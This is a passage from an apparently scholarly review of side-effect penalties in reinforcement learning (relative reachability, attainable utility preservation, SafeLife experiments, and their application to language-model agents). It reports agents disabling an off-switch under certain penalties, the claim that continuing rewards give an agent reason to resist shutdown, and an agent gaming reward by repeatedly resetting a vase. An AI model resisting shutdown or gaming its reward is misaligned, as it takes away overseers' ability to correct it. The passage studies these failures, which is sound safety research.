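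| Deviation measure | Baseline | Interference (Sushi) | Offsetting (Vase) | Magnitude insensitivity (Box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | Avoided | Avoided | Not avoided |
| Unreachability | Inaction | Avoided | Avoided only without discounting | Not avoided |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Avoided | Avoided | Not avoided |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Not avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
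| Relative reachability | Inaction | Avoided | Avoided only without discounting, penalising decreases alone | Avoided |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Attainable utility | Starting state | Not avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Attainable utility | Inaction | Avoided | Sometimes avoided when penalising decreases alone | Avoided |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

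Discounting matters in the Vase world because it takes a few steps to get from a state with an intact vase to one with a broken vase. With discounting, the broken states therefore count as slightly less reachable than if the agent had done nothing, and the agent is penalized for this until it breaks the vase. Without discounting, a state a few steps away counts as fully reachable, so this penalty disappears. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the occasional success of attainable utility in this cell to the learning algorithm failing to converge, so it isn't evidence for the measure.

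One of the passes in the table is an accident. The agent in Sushi can never return to the starting state, so unreachability from that state is always 1 and has no effect on behaviour. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, the paper's first author, called this an artefact of the gridworld. She also said that in her first version of the Vase world, the agent kept putting the vase back on the belt and taking it off again for more reward. She fixed this by arranging the squares so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back.

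Box is the only one of the three worlds in which an agent without a penalty usually behaved badly. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 the unwanted behaviour, that agent scored 0.8 in Sushi, 0.98 in Vase and 0 in Box. Penalties with either of the two inaction baselines raised the Sushi score close to 1, but the agent already left the dish alone most of the time without one. Sushi and Vase are therefore mainly useful for checking that the penalty does no harm of its own, and the main evidence here that it prevents side effects comes from a single small board.

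The way β was chosen weakens the evidence further. For each penalty in each environment, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the highest hidden performance score. A designer who could compute that score would not need a penalty. The experiments therefore show that a good β exists for the combinations of penalty and environment that succeeded, but not how to find it when the hidden score is unknown.

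### The first tests of AUP

Turner and colleagues handled the weight differently. Their penalty for taking action a in state s is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the total auxiliary reward the agent could expect if it took action a now and from then on did its best on goal i. They divide this by Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op), the total the agent could expect across all the goals after doing nothing, and multiply by a weight λ before subtracting it from the task reward. The division puts λ on the same scale everywhere. When the agent reaches its goal and the episode ends, it can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so every Qᵢ(s, a) is zero and the ratio is exactly 1. Reaching the goal then brings 1 − λ in total, and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. The main tests used the same λ, 0.67, in all five worlds.

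For each trial, the researchers generated 30 auxiliary goals, each a reward function that gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. None of these goals had anything to do with boxes or vases, yet in the box world five were enough for the penalty to work. Turner and colleagues argue that if the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve others, it would take an enormous number of random goals to find one resembling "don't have side effects". They take the result as a sign that these abilities are correlated. Wedging a box in a corner, for example, makes many states harder to reach, which lowers what the agent can achieve on almost any goal.

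Two of the five worlds were the box world and the vase on the belt. In another, the agent had to get past a person pacing back and forth without bumping into them, and in another it had to leave alone a pallet that was moving towards someone. In the off-switch world, the episode ended after two steps unless the agent disabled a switch, and it could not reach its goal in time without doing so. The best outcome there was for the agent to accept being switched off. Turner and colleagues compared full AUP with versions that changed one design choice:

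| Agent | Box | Pacing person | Off-switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP (stepwise baseline, all changes, rollouts) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
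| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, decreases only) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The version without rollouts learned by trial and error, with no simulator, and passed four worlds out of five. It failed on the off-switch because of the delayed effects described above. Take an auxiliary goal that gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because Qᵢ is calculated as if the agent will act optimally from the next step on, which includes disabling the switch then. The calculated difference is 1 point, but the real difference between staying on and being shut down is 250. The full version simulated nine steps ahead with a perfect model and found the real difference.

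Turner and colleagues attributed AUP's advantage over relative reachability to its stepwise baseline and its penalty on every change, and did not claim that attainable utility was a better measure. They expected relative reachability to pass all five worlds if it made the same two choices. But they expected AUP to scale better, because the computation needed to find reachability between all pairs of states grows quickly with the number of states.

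Krakovna and colleagues also tried an off-switch world, taken from Turner's group, but only with the starting state and inaction baselines. With the inaction baseline, their results agreed with Turner's: penalties on decreases led the agent to disable the switch, and penalties on all changes did not. With the starting state baseline, Turner's agent disabled the switch, but every penalty that Krakovna's group tried left it alone. The penalty weight may explain this difference, because Turner's agent also spared the switch when λ was above 1, and Krakovna's group could pick a different β for each world. If so, an apparent fault in a baseline can depend on the choice of weight.

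*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reported that AUP, using just one random auxiliary goal, avoided many side effects in SafeLife, a much larger game.

### Deriving the penalty from future tasks

The formulas so far rest on intuition about what a side effect is. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) instead starts from why side effects matter, which is that somebody may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Breaking a vase while crossing a room would make no difference if no task could follow, but it could reduce later reward if the next task might be to put flowers in the vase.

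Because the next task is unknown, the method assigns equal probability to every possible future task, each of which is to reach one particular state. Besides its task reward, the agent receives an auxiliary reward for how well it could complete these future tasks, on average, from its current state. A future task that takes n steps has value γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor.

This reward alone brings back the sushi problem, because the agent would protect the dish for future tasks that involve sushi. So Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary second agent, which has followed a baseline policy such as doing nothing and now attempts the same future task. The real agent earns the reward only once both have finished the task. If it needs n steps and the second agent needs n′, the value is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. When the second agent can never finish because the person has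 eaten the sushi, the task is worth nothing, and the real agent has no reason to save the dish.

In an environment without randomness, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability. Suppose the second agent needs three steps and the real one needs five. The future-task reward is γ⁵, and the relative reachability penalty is γ³ − γ⁵. The agent can't influence the γ³ term, which depends only on the baseline, so raising the reward lowers the penalty by the same amount. If the real agent needs only one step, it earns only γ³, just as relative reachability gives no credit for improvements.

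The derivation also produced a definition of interference, which had previously been described only through an example about sushi. An auxiliary reward creates an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, some policy does better than the baseline policy. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method never creates this incentive in an environment without randomness, but they could not extend the proof to random events. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should let that happen and should not break the vase the other nine times. That requires comparing its actions with what would have happened on that particular occasion, not with an average over all occasions. A simulator can do this by replaying the same random numbers, but the researchers did not know how to do it outside a simulator.

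They tested the method on Sushi, the box world, a vase world with no belt, and two versions of Sokoban, where the agent collects coins and boxes stand in the way. This time they set β without the hidden score, taking the highest value at which the agent still earned full task reward. Without the auxiliary reward, the agent caused one side effect per episode in the vase and box worlds, two in the smaller Sokoban and three in the larger. Calculating the future-task values exactly reduced this to zero everywhere except the larger Sokoban, where the calculation ran out of memory. A small neural network that estimated the values could handle every world, but the agent still averaged 0.12 side effects per episode in the vase world, 0.22 in the box world, 0.53 in the smaller Sokoban and 1.04 in the larger. In Sushi, adding the baseline reduced the network version's interference from 0.64 to 0.05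 per episode.

These agents had no simulator for the baseline. They estimated the result of doing nothing from the times they had happened to do nothing during training, and otherwise assumed that the state would stay the same. On these boards, that worked about as well as an exact model. This result and the one from the AUP agent without rollouts are evidence that a penalty can sometimes work without a full world model. However, the boards are tiny, and an agent that moves around one at random will have tried the no-op almost everywhere.

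### Second thoughts about the stepwise baseline

The 2020 paper also argued against the stepwise baseline, which had done best in both sets of experiments. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. An inaction rollout predicts this, so the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the open door is the default and closing it would not reduce the penalty, so the agent leaves it open and the vase breaks.

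*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika on LessWrong, 2020) gives a more alarming version. A car agent accelerates, and if it then does nothing, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The agent was already penalized for the collision when it accelerated, so it gains nothing by braking and would probably be penalized for that too.

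Closing the door and braking are both offsetting, which the earlier experiments had counted as a fault. Krakovna's revised view was that offsetting is bad when the agent undoes what its task was meant to achieve, such as rescuing the vase, and good when it cleans up after a step it took to complete the task. The stepwise baseline prevents both kinds. She recommended going back to the baseline of inaction from the start of the episode and relying on the task reward to prevent the bad kind. If the agent earned reward for every step that the vase was intact, instead of once for removing it from the belt, it would lose reward by putting the vase back.

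*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) found problems with this remedy. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other side effects of staying in the rewarded states. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task also has a reason to resist being switched off. Krakovna had also suggested restarting the baseline each time the agent earns a reward, but she told AXRP that this kind of fix felt "a bit hacky" and that she had no good answer. By then, the best-known advocate of the combination with the best record in the gridworlds no longer recommended it, and nobody had a replacement that handled both the vase and the door.

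### Objections and replies

All these baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues themselves noted that this fails when an agent is driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Setting the baseline at the start of the episode doesn't always help, as Lindner and colleagues point out, because an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving. They also note that the rollouts assume the agent will do nothing after its next action, so it can consider jumping but can't plan how to land.

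One reply is that the baseline should represent what happens by default, whether or not that is good, because it is meant to filter out events that the agent didn't cause. This is reasonable for the sushi example but much less convincing for a driver, who is responsible for the crash if he lets go of the wheel. The other reply is to use a better default, such as following the road. But someone has to write that policy for each kind of task, and a general penalty was attractive because it would avoid that work. In a gridworld, the designer includes a no-op among the actions. Krakovna told AXRP that "doing nothing" is not so well defined outside such toy environments, and called this a possible obstacle to using the method.

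Another objection is that these penalties work poorly in environments where small actions have large, unpredictable consequences. If moving across a room eventually changes the weather, then every action is a big deviation from inaction. Lindner and colleagues argue that a heavily weighted penalty would keep the agent from moving at all, while a lightly weighted one would permit real damage as well as harmless changes. Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent can foresee more of the differences it will make. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, instead of comparing two specific histories. As far as they knew in 2021, no one had turned this into a working method.

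A penalty on every change also discourages good changes. Lindner and colleagues imagine an industrial agent that discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job. It should go ahead, but the penalty would discourage it. Penalizing only decreases in ability avoids some of this but creates the off-switch problem. Turner and colleagues accept losing some good changes, arguing that people must remain able to correct the agent and that this matters more if the task reward is probably wrong. How much good the agent forgoes depends on the penalty's weight. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of suitable weights may be narrow, so one reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

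The hardest objection to answer is that some states matter far more than others. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste. It will choose the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and the alternative gives off only oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't fix this, because the penalty measures the waste's mass rather than its harm. Relative reachability has a similar problem, since its average counts every state equally.

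In the comments under Krakovna's LessWrong post, Armstrong argued that an agent has to know that a dead pedestrian is bad and a startled pigeon is fine. Krakovna first replied that measures based on lost options already capture a good deal of this. Killing the pedestrian eliminates more options, so the agent receives a larger penalty without anyone having to tell it about pedestrians. Koen Holtman asked about choosing between cats and pigeons, where people have firm views that a count of options is unlikely to reproduce. Krakovna agreed that some knowledge of human preferences was probably unavoidable, but thought an agent might learn it by observing how people have arranged the world. Turner said that his main aim was to stop very capable agents from seizing power, and that he expected this to need no such knowledge.

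By 2021 Krakovna thought it was probably impossible to build a measure that was both useful and independent of human values. The relative reachability paper had already proposed giving each state its own weight and learning the weights from human feedback, citing the method of Christiano and colleagues as a way to do so. If people have to supply their preferences anyway, they might as well supply them for the whole reward, which weakens the case for a separate penalty. Krakovna told AXRP she was uncertain about this point, but she still thought a reward with a distinct low-impact part would be easier for people to interpret.

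## The largest test of a side-effect penalty: the SafeLife experiments

The gridworlds described so far have a few dozen states each, and their designers built most of them to expose one particular fault. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a much harder test in *SafeLife 1.0*. They worried that small handmade levels encourage "safety by overfitting", where a method passes only because it happens to suit a few boards.

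### A game in which small changes spread

SafeLife is also played on a grid, 26 squares by 26 in the benchmark levels, but the squares follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Each square, or cell, is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and all other cells stay the same. Some patterns never change, some repeat, and some spread chaotically.

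Removing one cell can therefore cause temporary damage or destroy the whole pattern. If the agent removes a cell from a two-by-two block, the gap has three living neighbours and the cell grows back. If it removes the end cell from a row of three, the remaining two have only one living neighbour each and die. The agent freezes the eight cells around it, so the gap in the block fills only after the agent moves away, but cells further off can die at once.

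The agent can move, create or destroy a neighbouring cell, or do nothing. In *append* tasks it earns three points for each living cell it creates in marked blue squares, and in *prune* tasks it earns one point for each red cell it removes. Green patterns often lie next to the targets or are tangled with them. The reward does not depend on these patterns, so they serve the same purpose as the vase. Some levels also contain spawners, which produce yellow cells at random. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others.

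Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by running a copy of the level without the agent for as many steps as the episode lasted. Chaotic regions keep changing, so they then run both versions for another 1,000 steps and average where the green cells are. The score is the *earth-mover distance* between the two averages, the least work needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell by one square adds about 0.2 to the score, and destroying it adds 1.

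Researchers may use this score only for testing. A penalty used in training must not single out green cells, because that would be writing the missing term into the reward by hand.

Wainwright and Eckersley tried one simple penalty themselves. It subtracts a fixed amount for every cell that differs from its starting state, apart from the agent's own cell and its goals. The table gives their results without the penalty and with a weight of 1, as fractions of the maximum possible in each level:

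| Task | Task performance, without → with | Damage to green patterns, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Append, no spawners | 0.48 → 0.42 | 0.35 → 0.21 |
| Prune, no spawners | 0.76 → 0.70 | 0.27 → 0.19 |
| Append, spawners | 0.48 → 0.29 | 0.27 → 0.23 |
| Prune, spawners | 0.76 → 0.29 | 0.28 → 0.10 |

The penalty helped somewhat in levels where nothing moved by itself, but it made the agent much worse at its task in levels with spawners. In the prune levels with spawners, the agent also destroyed yellow cells as they appeared, and the disruption to yellow patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.87. This is the same interference seen in the sushi gridworld, although SafeLife was not designed to produce it. In a third kind of task, where the agent only had to reach the exit, a penalty weight of just 0.1 cut the share of completed levels from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage to green patterns.

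### Fitting AUP to a large game

Wainwright and Eckersley thought that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to an environment like this. Turner and colleagues took up the problem in 2020, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They put the number of states in SafeLife in the billions. The gridworld version of AUP, which penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, had used goals that gave every state its own random number. In SafeLife, an agent would need an enormous amount of experience to learn how to pursue such a goal. They replaced the goals with a single one that a network could learn, and trained in three phases:

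1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps, and an *autoencoder* trains on the screens it sees. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and tries to rebuild the input from that code. Here the code is a single number.
2. This number becomes the auxiliary reward. Over the next 1 million steps, a second network learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total auxiliary reward the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s.
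3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trains on the task reward minus λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)|. The second network no longer changes, and the weight λ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

If the network's estimate is 8 when the agent does nothing and 5 when it destroys a certain cell, the difference of 3 is multiplied by the final weight of 0.1, and the agent loses 0.3 points for destroying the cell. Nobody chose what the auxiliary reward should represent, and nothing in it refers to green cells.

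The penalty's weight starts low so that the agent learns its task first. If the weight is too high early on, the agent avoids the penalty by doing nothing and never learns anything else. Both values of Q come from the same network, so this version needs no simulator and no list of states. It also has no inaction rollouts, so it can penalise delayed harm only as far as the network's estimates already reflect it.

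### Results on four tasks

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with agents trained on the task reward alone, both using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm. They also tested the simple penalty on changed cells. Each agent trained on a set of eight random levels, and most tasks had four such sets, with several runs on each. They tuned their settings only on append-still-easy, the simplest append task, where "still" means that a level has no spawners.

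| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO | The simple penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-still | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

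AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, but by very different amounts. Its weakest overall result was on append-still, which has more green cells than the easy version. AUP left nearly two thirds of the damage, earned less reward, and needed about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for PPO.

The simple penalty's low side-effect scores are partly due to the choice of levels. In a level without spawners, the agent causes almost every change, so counting changed cells comes close to counting damaged green ones. The simple penalty earned a lower reward because it does not distinguish changes that are easy to reverse from those that are not. An agent that pushes a crate aside and could easily push it back gets the full penalty under the simple method and very little under AUP. AUP was clearly better on append-spawn, the only one of the four tasks where the surroundings changed randomly.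 That result best supports measuring lost abilities instead of changed cells, but it comes from a single task. Turner and colleagues did not test AUP on the navigation levels.

It is odd that a penalty should raise the task reward, especially since Wainwright and Eckersley had found a trade-off between performance and safety. In append-still-easy, AUP caught up with PPO after 1.4 million steps of training on the penalised reward, while PPO took about 2 million to level off. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty was acting as a *shaping reward*, an extra signal that guides an agent towards good behaviour while it is learning. Designers normally need to know the task to write a useful shaping reward, and Turner and colleagues did not explain how a penalty from an autoencoder trained on random play could serve as one. The gain may disappear in agents that have learned their task thoroughly,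 since they no longer need such guidance.

The choice of auxiliary goal mattered too. In one variant, Turner and colleagues skipped the autoencoder and used a fixed random combination of the pixels as the auxiliary reward. This variant matched AUP's reward on append-spawn and caused 48% fewer side effects than PPO, but it achieved little on the other three tasks.

### How sensitive the results were

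Turner and colleagues then varied the settings on append-still-easy. With the original settings but a new selection of random levels, AUP earned 98% as much reward as PPO and caused just over half of its side effects, compared with 27.8% in the first experiment on the same task. They note that AUP's performance seems to depend on which levels the generator produces, so none of the percentages in the table should be read as precise.

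In SafeLife, one auxiliary goal worked well and more than two worked poorly. Turner and colleagues had expected more goals to help, and in the gridworlds adding goals had reduced side effects without hurting performance on the task. They again suspect that the agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated, which would explain why extra goals are unnecessary, but not why they make the results worse.

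Side effects tended to increase when the researchers trained agents on 16 or 32 levels instead of eight, or on a new level in every episode. They scored the agents on the same levels they had trained on, so the main results don't show how an agent would behave on unfamiliar levels. Training on a new level in every episode comes closest to testing that. In that condition, even the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than PPO, and an AUP setting with a longer autoencoder code reduced them considerably without losing reward. With the single-number code, reward fell as the levels became more varied, perhaps because one number can't summarise so many different boards.

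Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious. At still higher weights it stopped moving altogether, so only a limited range of weights was useful. Lindner and colleagues raised this as a general worry a year later.

Computing power was not much of an obstacle. An AUP run took about eight hours on one graphics processor, compared with six for PPO. In 2017, Christiano's group had needed about a day on a similar machine to train each Atari agent. By 2020, both methods had therefore worked with neural networks in games with far too many states to list, using computing power within a university group's budget. The evidence for AUP was thinner, since it came from one game instead of seven and involved no human judges. Still, side-effect penalties had been tested beyond the smallest boards, so a lack of such tests can't explain the preference method's later lead.

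### Attempts after 2020

Turner and colleagues wrote that they expected AUP to "continue to scale to useful applications". Later published research mostly used environments the size of SafeLife or smaller.

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, also used SafeLife but removed the side-effect penalty from the reward. They trained a separate "safe agent" only to avoid side effects, using a signal that the game supplies at every step. They then penalized the agent doing the task whenever its action probabilities differed from the safe agent's. A safe agent trained on one task could guide an agent on another without further training. In tests on 100 levels not used in training, this method did about as well in most tasks as subtracting the penalty from the reward. In prune levels with moving patterns, the agent trained with the ordinary penalty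 caused little damage because it did very little, while the agents guided by a safe agent learned the task. The method still requires a measure of side effects, which SafeLife provided but anyone using the method elsewhere would have to supply.

Later work on defining side effects returned to gridworlds. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, considered an agent that starts with an imperfect objective and learns the true one only later. They showed that its best policy trades off the reward it can see against its ability to do a range of future tasks, which gives penalties like AUP a firmer justification. They tested the idea in two gridworlds. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner repeats the SafeLife results and concedes that calling AUP a method that "avoids side effects" had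 until then been an informal judgement. *Be Considerate* (2021) objects that AUP and relative reachability count only the agent's own future abilities. It proposes letting the designer set how much the agent weighs its effects on others, and tests this in gridworlds too.

Other researchers penalised irreversible actions more directly. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a robot-learning agent calls a person when it may be stuck. The person resets the environment and labels which recent states were irreversible, and the agent then receives a lower reward in such states than any the task can give. Human judgement thus replaces a formula for measuring change. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combines an estimate of how reversible each action is with a rollback operation that undoes bad actions. In two benchmark environments, this reduced catastrophic failures and illegal actions by over 99% compared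 with plain Q-learning, but most of the benefit came from the rollback. The method has not yet been extended to deep neural networks.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) contains the only known use of AUP's formula with language models. It applies the formula when a finished model chooses an action, not during training. The method is meant to let weaker models restrain a stronger one. A main model scores each available action for usefulness, and five smaller models score the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The penalty for an action adds up how far each smaller model's score for it differs from that model's score for a cautious baseline action. The system then picks the action with the highest usefulness score minus λ times the penalty.

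Overman and Bayati adjust λ after each step. With a target violation rate of 15%, λ rises by 0.085 after a step with one avoidable violation and falls by 0.015 after a step with none. They tested this on text adventure games in which people had labelled unethical actions. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% and the reward stayed about the same, going from 54.0 to 55.5. With a stricter target of 5%, violations fell to 6.2%, but the reward also fell, to 39.5.

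This solves the old problem of how to set the weight, but only where violations can be detected after they happen. The games have no do-nothing action, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations. The formula has the same form as AUP's, but it uses judgements about right and wrong, whereas AUP measured only what the agent could still achieve.

No published work up to autumn 2026 is known to have trained a language model with relative reachability, AUP or a closely related penalty, though a company could have tried one without publishing the result. Recent papers on language-model agents cite these penalties as precedents for other work. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites relative reachability and proposes labelling software tools with how reversible their actions are. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) also cites it, and remarks that for language-model agents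 the question has "mostly been asked at evaluation time". *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) cites AUP in a research agenda for groups of agents, and recommends starting the theory from "small models whose dependencies can be enumerated".

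## What each method has to compute

The computational explanation is that a side-effect penalty needs both a list of the environment's states and a world model, and that preference learning spread because it needs neither. This can be checked against the published algorithms. The table shows what each method needs at every training step to turn what the agent has just done into a number.

| Needed at each training step | Preference learning | Exact relative reachability | AUP with learned values |
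|---|---|---|---|
| Record of behaviour | Observations and actions | The full state | An observation and an action |
| Something to compare it with | Nothing | The state that would have followed a no-op | The value of a no-op in the same situation |
| A no-op among the actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers to work out | One score | The reachability of every state, from both the present state and the baseline | Two values for each auxiliary goal |
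| A world model | No | Yes, for the baseline | No, unless it uses inaction rollouts |

Preference learning has the fewest things to compute, but unlike the penalties, it needs people who can judge the behaviour. It doesn't need the full state. Christiano and colleagues' Atari reward model scored the last four screens. They suggested that where recent observations leave out too much, a network could process the whole sequence of observations instead.

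### Counting states

Relative reachability averages over all states, and any state might be the current state or the baseline, so the exact calculation needs a reachability value for every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues filled in a table of these values from the agent's experience, starting with each state reachable only from itself. Whenever the agent moved from one state to another, the program updated every pair that the new step might connect.

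With 100 states, the table has 10,000 entries. With a billion states, roughly the scale of SafeLife, it has 10¹⁸, and at four bytes per entry it would fill four million terabytes. Text has far more states. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the number of states as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the maximum text length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, so the table would need about 10⁹⁴⁰ entries.

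Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that the measure in its exact form "is not tractable for environments more complex than gridworlds", because the calculation covers all pairs of states and the baseline comes from a simulator.

But an average over a huge set of states can be estimated from a sample. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a set of representative states and training the agent to reach each of them. A random sample of 1,000 states would usually give the average to within about 0.03, if the agent could work out how reachable each one was. Choosing the sample is harder because, as Christiano's group remarked when discussing earlier work on preferences, a randomly generated state in a large environment will usually be impossible to reach. The sample would probably have to come from states that the agent had already visited.

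AUP avoids the problem because the version that Turner and colleagues ran in SafeLife learned the value of an auxiliary goal instead of listing states. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites 2021 work by Grinsztajn and colleagues, who also avoided a list by learning to estimate reversibility from the order in which observations occur. In recordings of a room, a whole vase may appear before a broken one but never after it, while an open door appears both before and after a closed one. If a network can reliably predict which of two observations came first, the change between them is probably hard to undo.

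The size of the state space therefore explains why exact relative reachability stayed in gridworlds, but not why AUP went no further than SafeLife.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

The claim about world models is also only partly right. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator, but only to find out what would have happened after a no-op. The AUP agent in SafeLife didn't use a simulator, because its network learned from experience to estimate the value of doing nothing.

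AUP still requires an action that counts as doing nothing, and Turner and colleagues noted that some environments don't have one. They also warned that the agent might have distant effects that its auxiliary values would not reflect, and noted that nobody had tested AUP where an agent sees only part of its environment. In SafeLife, the agent saw a 25-by-25-square window, which covered almost the whole board. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) treats partial observability as the main obstacle. It describes impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require observable states and advanced agents work in settings that nobody can observe fully.

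Computers have many such hidden changes. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file. The command may print nothing, and the loss shows up only when something later tries to read the file. A penalty calculated from the screen would miss the deletion, and so would a person comparing two recordings of the screen, unless they could tell from the command. Preference learning would still produce a score that left out the harm, and training would continue. It has fewer requirements than a side-effect penalty partly because it doesn't try to measure side effects.

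### What a penalty would mean for a text generator

Preference learning reached frontier training through language models, so it matters whether a side-effect penalty could also have been used to train them. The argument here is an inference from the definitions, not a published result.

*From r to Q* (2024) describes text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far, and an action is the next token, which is added to the end of the state. The model therefore never removes a token. Once a reply begins with "The", the model can no longer reach any reply that begins with another word.

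Suppose that relative reachability counts only finished texts of 100 tokens as states, ignores distance, and uses a no-op that leaves the text unchanged. Before the first token, the model can reach all of these texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it can reach only one in 50,000 of them afterwards, so the deviation is 1 − 1/50,000, or 0.99998. The second token rules out nearly all the remaining texts, for a deviation of about 0.00002. These numbers are the same whichever tokens the model chooses, so an apology and an insult of the same length get the same penalty, which gives training no reason to favour either.

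This calculation took only one division, even though there are 10⁴⁷⁰ texts, because a text can only be extended into texts that begin with it. So relative reachability fails for a text generator because it doesn't measure anything useful, and more computing power would not fix that.

AUP does a little better because tokens can affect auxiliary goals differently. For example, an English first word makes the goal of replying entirely in French unattainable. But a penalty for answering in English has nothing to do with harm. Random auxiliary goals worked in SafeLife because damage to a pattern was permanent and left the agent less able to do many other things. A reply rules out only the other replies the model could have given, and the model can give any of those the next time someone asks. The harm from text happens to people, for example when a reader takes the wrong dose of a medicine. The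 state doesn't include the reader, so a penalty calculated from the state can't reflect that harm.

Doing nothing is hard to define here too. Krakovna and colleagues specify that a no-op has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. In a text generator, that would be a pause that leaves the text unchanged. A pause is well defined, but it is never a real alternative to answering, because the reader is still waiting. Ending the text early is a real alternative, but it can be harmful, as when a reply stops after "It is safe to take both tablets" and leaves out "only if your doctor agrees". A refusal is also text, and it leaves the person worse off if they needed the answer. The designer could instead count as doing nothing whatever token the model would have written before the current round of training, but the penalty would then measure how much the model had changed, not its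 effect on the world.

Preference learning has none of these difficulties. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes a formulation in which every token receives zero reward until the model ends its reply, and the whole reply then gets one score. Nobody has to work out what would have happened if the model had written something else.

### Doing nothing on a computer

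The definitions make more sense for an agent that runs commands, edits files or fills in web forms. The files are a state outside the text that the agent can permanently lose. A no-op can mean sending no command that turn.

If nothing else is running on the computer, a no-op would leave the state unchanged, so the stepwise baseline requires no prediction. If other programs are running, a trainer can often copy the whole environment, run the command in only one copy, and compare the results. Agents that practise in *sandboxes* (isolated copies of a computer system) could therefore have much the same perfect simulator that Krakovna's group had in its gridworlds. Such a simulator now often exists when agents train on software tasks, though in 2019 it was reasonable to expect one only for toy environments. It is still missing when the agent works with real customers or live websites.

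Doing nothing is harder to define when other people depend on the agent. An agent that handles refunds and doesn't reply to a request has in effect refused it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes an alternative that Kosoy proposed in 2021, in which the reference point is an agent that hands every decision to a human. She proposed it for judging how well an agent performs, but it might also serve as a baseline for a penalty. It suits the refund case better than silence does, but it also requires predicting what the human would have done. The version of AUP's formula that Overman and Bayati applied to language models likewise needs a designated cautious action in every state.

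### Language models as world models

When no sandbox is available, something has to predict what an action would do. In 2025 several groups were already using language models for this, for example to predict how a website would respond before an agent clicked on anything. These systems, called *language world models*, take the history of an interaction and the agent's next action and write out what the environment would return.

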